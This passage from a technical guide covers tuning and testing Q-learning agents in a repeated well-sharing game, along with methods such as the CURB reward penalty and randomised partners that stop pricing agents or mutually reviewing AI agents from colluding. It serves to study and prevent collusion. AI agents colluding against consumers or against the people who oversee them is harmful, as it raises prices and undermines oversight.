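Barfuss and Meylahn's successful runs of this game used α = 0.3 and K = 2,048, though they did not try to find the best values. Their wider tests favoured α of 0.1 or 0.2 with K between 3,000 and 5,000. Reasonable starting ranges are therefore 0.1 to 0.3 for α and 2,000 to 5,000 for K.

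The controllers should then need on the order of 100,000 rounds, which would take more than 11 years at one round an hour, so they must train in simulation. A simulator that runs 100,000 rounds a second could train 1,000 pairs for 500,000 rounds each in under an hour and a half.

The table summarises the settings for two agents with a memory of one round.

| Setting | Effect of raising it | If too low | If too high | Evidence |
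|---|---|---|---|---|
| **γ** | Later rewards count for more | Only defection is stable | Learning is slow | Strong for the minimum, weaker for the upper end |
| **ε** | More chances to leave defection, but more slips | Agents stay stuck or rely on outdated estimates | Cooperation breaks down | Strong for the upper limit, moderate for the best value |
| **α** | Faster but noisier learning | Agents keep acting on their starting values | Agents often end up defecting | Moderate, and the effect can reverse in other settings |
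| **K** | Less noise, but fewer updates | Estimates are unreliable | Agents can stay stuck in defection | Weak, with no consistent effect across tests |

### Tests before deployment

The failure thresholds below are judgements for the well example, not published standards. The authority should turn off exploration and learning for the forced-defection, unfamiliar-partner and exploiter tests, so that it measures what the controllers have already learned.

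| Test | What to do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Random starts** | Train 1,000 pairs from random Q-values for 500,000 rounds | Fewer than 75% play win-stay, lose-shift |
| **Forced defection** | Make one controller pump extra once | Cooperation does not return within two rounds, or the defector gains |
| **Unfamiliar partners** | Mix controllers from separate runs and with different settings | Controllers that cooperated in training no longer do |
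| **Exploiter** | Find the most profitable strategy against each controller | It earns more than 1 per round, or the controller averages below 0 against any strategy |
| **Small changes** | Raise and lower each setting slightly | Cooperation falls much more than the formulas predict |

A designer should test many random starts, because a small sample can mislead. If 16 of 20 pairs of agents cooperate, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 58% to 92%, using the method that Barfuss and Meylahn used. If 800 of 1,000 do, it runs from 77% to 82%. The designer should also continue some runs for much longer, because agents can seem to have settled when they have not. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) shows two simulated pairs with almost identical starting strategies. Both seemed stable for more than 200 steps, and then they moved to very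 different strategies.

**Forced defection.** If cooperation returns after a forced defection, that doesn't prove that the agents punish defection. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated Calvano and colleagues' price-cut test on 1,024 pairs of pricing agents. After a forced cut, prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs. But when the researchers forced one agent to raise its price, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible starting point led to the same long-run outcome, so prices would have returned after any disturbance.

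The well example has the same problem. Two controllers that always cooperate would also return to cooperation after a forced defection, although they never punish it. The authority should therefore measure the defector's reward as well. At γ = 0.99, cooperating brings 1.99 over two rounds. Defecting once brings 1.25 against a win-stay, lose-shift partner and 2.24 against a partner that always cooperates.

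A designer can test agents with partners they did not train with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). The average was 0.67 when agents played their training partners and 0.13 when they played unfamiliar ones. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion fell by 72% on average when the new rival had different costs from the old one.

The well's controllers should do better with strangers, because they have only two actions and most of them learn the same strategy. An impatient partner is more of a problem, because with γ = 0.2 it would gain by defecting on a win-stay, lose-shift controller. The test should also include partners with fixed strategies, such as grim trigger. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired their pricing agents with a grim-trigger partner, the agents undercut the partner, which then punished them permanently.

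An exploiter, the best possible strategy against a frozen agent, may reveal a profitable longer plan that a single forced defection misses. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but exploiters raised profits by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had found an average gain of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute the earlier results but describe them as one-step losses, while their own figure covers whole sequences of moves. Their agents also trained for a fixed two million steps instead of until their strategies had settled.

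In the well example, the authority can try all 16 memory-one strategies against each controller. None of them earns more than 1 per round against win-stay, lose-shift. But the controller averages −0.125 against a partner that always defects, so a frozen controller fails the test.

Leaving learning on may not fix this quickly. With K = 2,048, a batch lasts about 85 days at one round an hour, and the controller can't change its strategy until the batch ends. It would lose about 256 in reward over that time. A simple safeguard is to switch the controller to always defect if its average reward stays below zero for, say, 50 rounds.

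A designer can test the settings by changing them slightly. If the controllers play win-stay, lose-shift, lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.95 should leave mutual cooperation at about 82% of rounds, and raising the exploration rate ε from 0.1 to 0.15 should lower it to about 74%. A much larger fall would mean that the settings are close to a point where cooperation collapses.

Barfuss and colleagues show that such a change can be abrupt. They modelled two agents whose shared environment can collapse if they defect, like a well that can run dry. The agents ended up defecting from every starting point tested when γ was below 0.7, and cooperating from every one when it was above 0.85. Between those values, the result depended on the starting point. Learning took roughly ten times as long at about γ = 0.75 as at high values, so unusually slow learning can be a warning sign of such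 a change.

The direction of the change mattered too. When the researchers slowly raised γ while the agents kept learning, cooperation began at about 0.83, but when they lowered it again, cooperation lasted until γ fell to 0.7. The authority should therefore test changes in both directions, on pairs that are already running as well as on new ones.

### Software for these calculations

A designer can do much of this with free software. Barfuss Lab's *CRLD* introduces pyCRLD, a Python package that calculates the average effect of each update instead of simulating individual rounds. This makes it fast enough to map which starting points lead to cooperation. The package's short example is a stag hunt (T = 0.8, R = 1), so a designer who copies it to model the well must change the payoffs and add memory.

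*Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) provides a prisoner's dilemma in which agents remember one round, and scripts that raise and lower γ. It describes the package as early-stage. *Learning dynamics*, a chapter of an open course, derives the equations and compares them with the code.

pyCRLD averages out chance, so it cannot show agents escaping defection by luck. To study those escapes, a designer can use the batch-learning code that Barfuss and Meylahn published. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have released their test scripts and their trained pricing agents. *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* proposes a fast way to simulate larger groups of learners in simple games.

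### When cooperation is unwanted

If the agents are rival water sellers, the designer wants to prevent cooperation, so a pair that reliably cooperates fails the tests. The designer can change the settings that made cooperation possible, but this can also make the agents worse at their work. At ε = 0.1, a γ below 0.23 rules out both cooperative equilibria, but an agent that acts once an hour with γ = 0.2 gives practically no weight to the next day, so it couldn't prepare for a dry spell. Raising ε above 0.5 also rules out win-stay, lose-shift, but the agent would then take the action that looks worse in more than a quarter of rounds.

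**Limiting what agents see.** Agents can't respond to a defection they don't observe. In the reputation model by Geng and colleagues, cooperation requires γq > c/b, so the designer can prevent cooperation by lowering q, which measures how often reputations are visible. For payoffs like those of the well, q would have to be below about 0.2.

Limiting what agents observe seems to work less well in markets. Sivachandran and Paleja cite work by Calvano and colleagues in which collusion weakened only modestly when sellers observed each other imperfectly. Hiding the rival's price completely can even backfire. Agents that Eschenbaum and colleagues trained this way kept prices high against partners they had not trained with. A designer should therefore test any such restriction with unfamiliar partners before relying on it.

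**Changing partners.** Separating a pair of agents should disrupt cooperation that depends on habits they developed together. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results with strangers support this, though agents that keep learning can start to collude again after tens of thousands of rounds. A developer whose AI agents review one another's work could assign reviewers at random and hide the authors' names, but nobody can reassign the rivals in a real market.

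**Penalising retaliation.** Sivachandran and Paleja propose changing the reward itself. Their method, CURB, subtracts a penalty that depends on how differently an agent acts after its rival cooperates and after it defects:

new reward = reward − λ × distance

The distance is 0 if the agent behaves the same way in both cases and 1 if its behaviour in the two never overlaps. Suppose a seller charges the high price 95% of the time after its rival did, and 5% of the time after its rival undercut it. The distance is 0.9, so with λ = 0.5, the seller loses 0.45 per round. Sivachandran and Paleja proved that a large enough penalty removes every equilibrium in which threats of punishment sustain collusion. In experiments, the method substantially reduced collusion among Q-learners in two kinds of market and also worked for deep Q-learners in one of them.

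The proof does not cover high prices that agents maintain without threats. Sivachandran and Paleja assume that colluding Q-learners use reward and punishment, as Calvano and colleagues had suggested. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue instead that collusion lasts because the agents never try the price cuts that would be profitable. If so, removing retaliation may not be enough to prevent collusion. CURB also biases learning towards the competitive outcome, which could help in such cases, but only experiments support this part.

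The penalty can also fall on honest competitors, because a seller that always chooses the most profitable reply to its rival's last price also charges less after the rival cuts its price. And a firm that profits from collusion has no reason to install CURB unless someone requires it.

**Improving the update rule.** A designer could make agents update their estimates for every price, which led to competitive prices in Asker and colleagues' experiments. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, that result applies to agents that consider only immediate profit, so it may not hold for those that also weigh future profit.

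A designer can measure harm to outsiders directly and subtract it from the agents' reward. In the market used by Calvano and colleagues, moving from competitive to monopoly prices raises each seller's profit by about 0.11 per potential buyer. It also lowers consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, by about 0.39. If a third of that loss were subtracted from each seller's reward, each would gain 0.11 and lose 0.13, so both sellers would prefer the competitive price. Private sellers are unlikely to choose such a reward, but a public body that runs its own agents could.

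**Changing the market's rules.** Sivachandran and Paleja report that Banchio and Skrzypacz disrupted collusion in advertising auctions by switching from a first-price to a second-price format. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidders gain if they all bid low. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so it can't reduce its payment by bidding lower. In other studies, an online marketplace sets rules or adjusts payoffs to discourage collusion among its sellers. These methods don't require access to the sellers' algorithms, but they work only where someone has the authority to change the rules.
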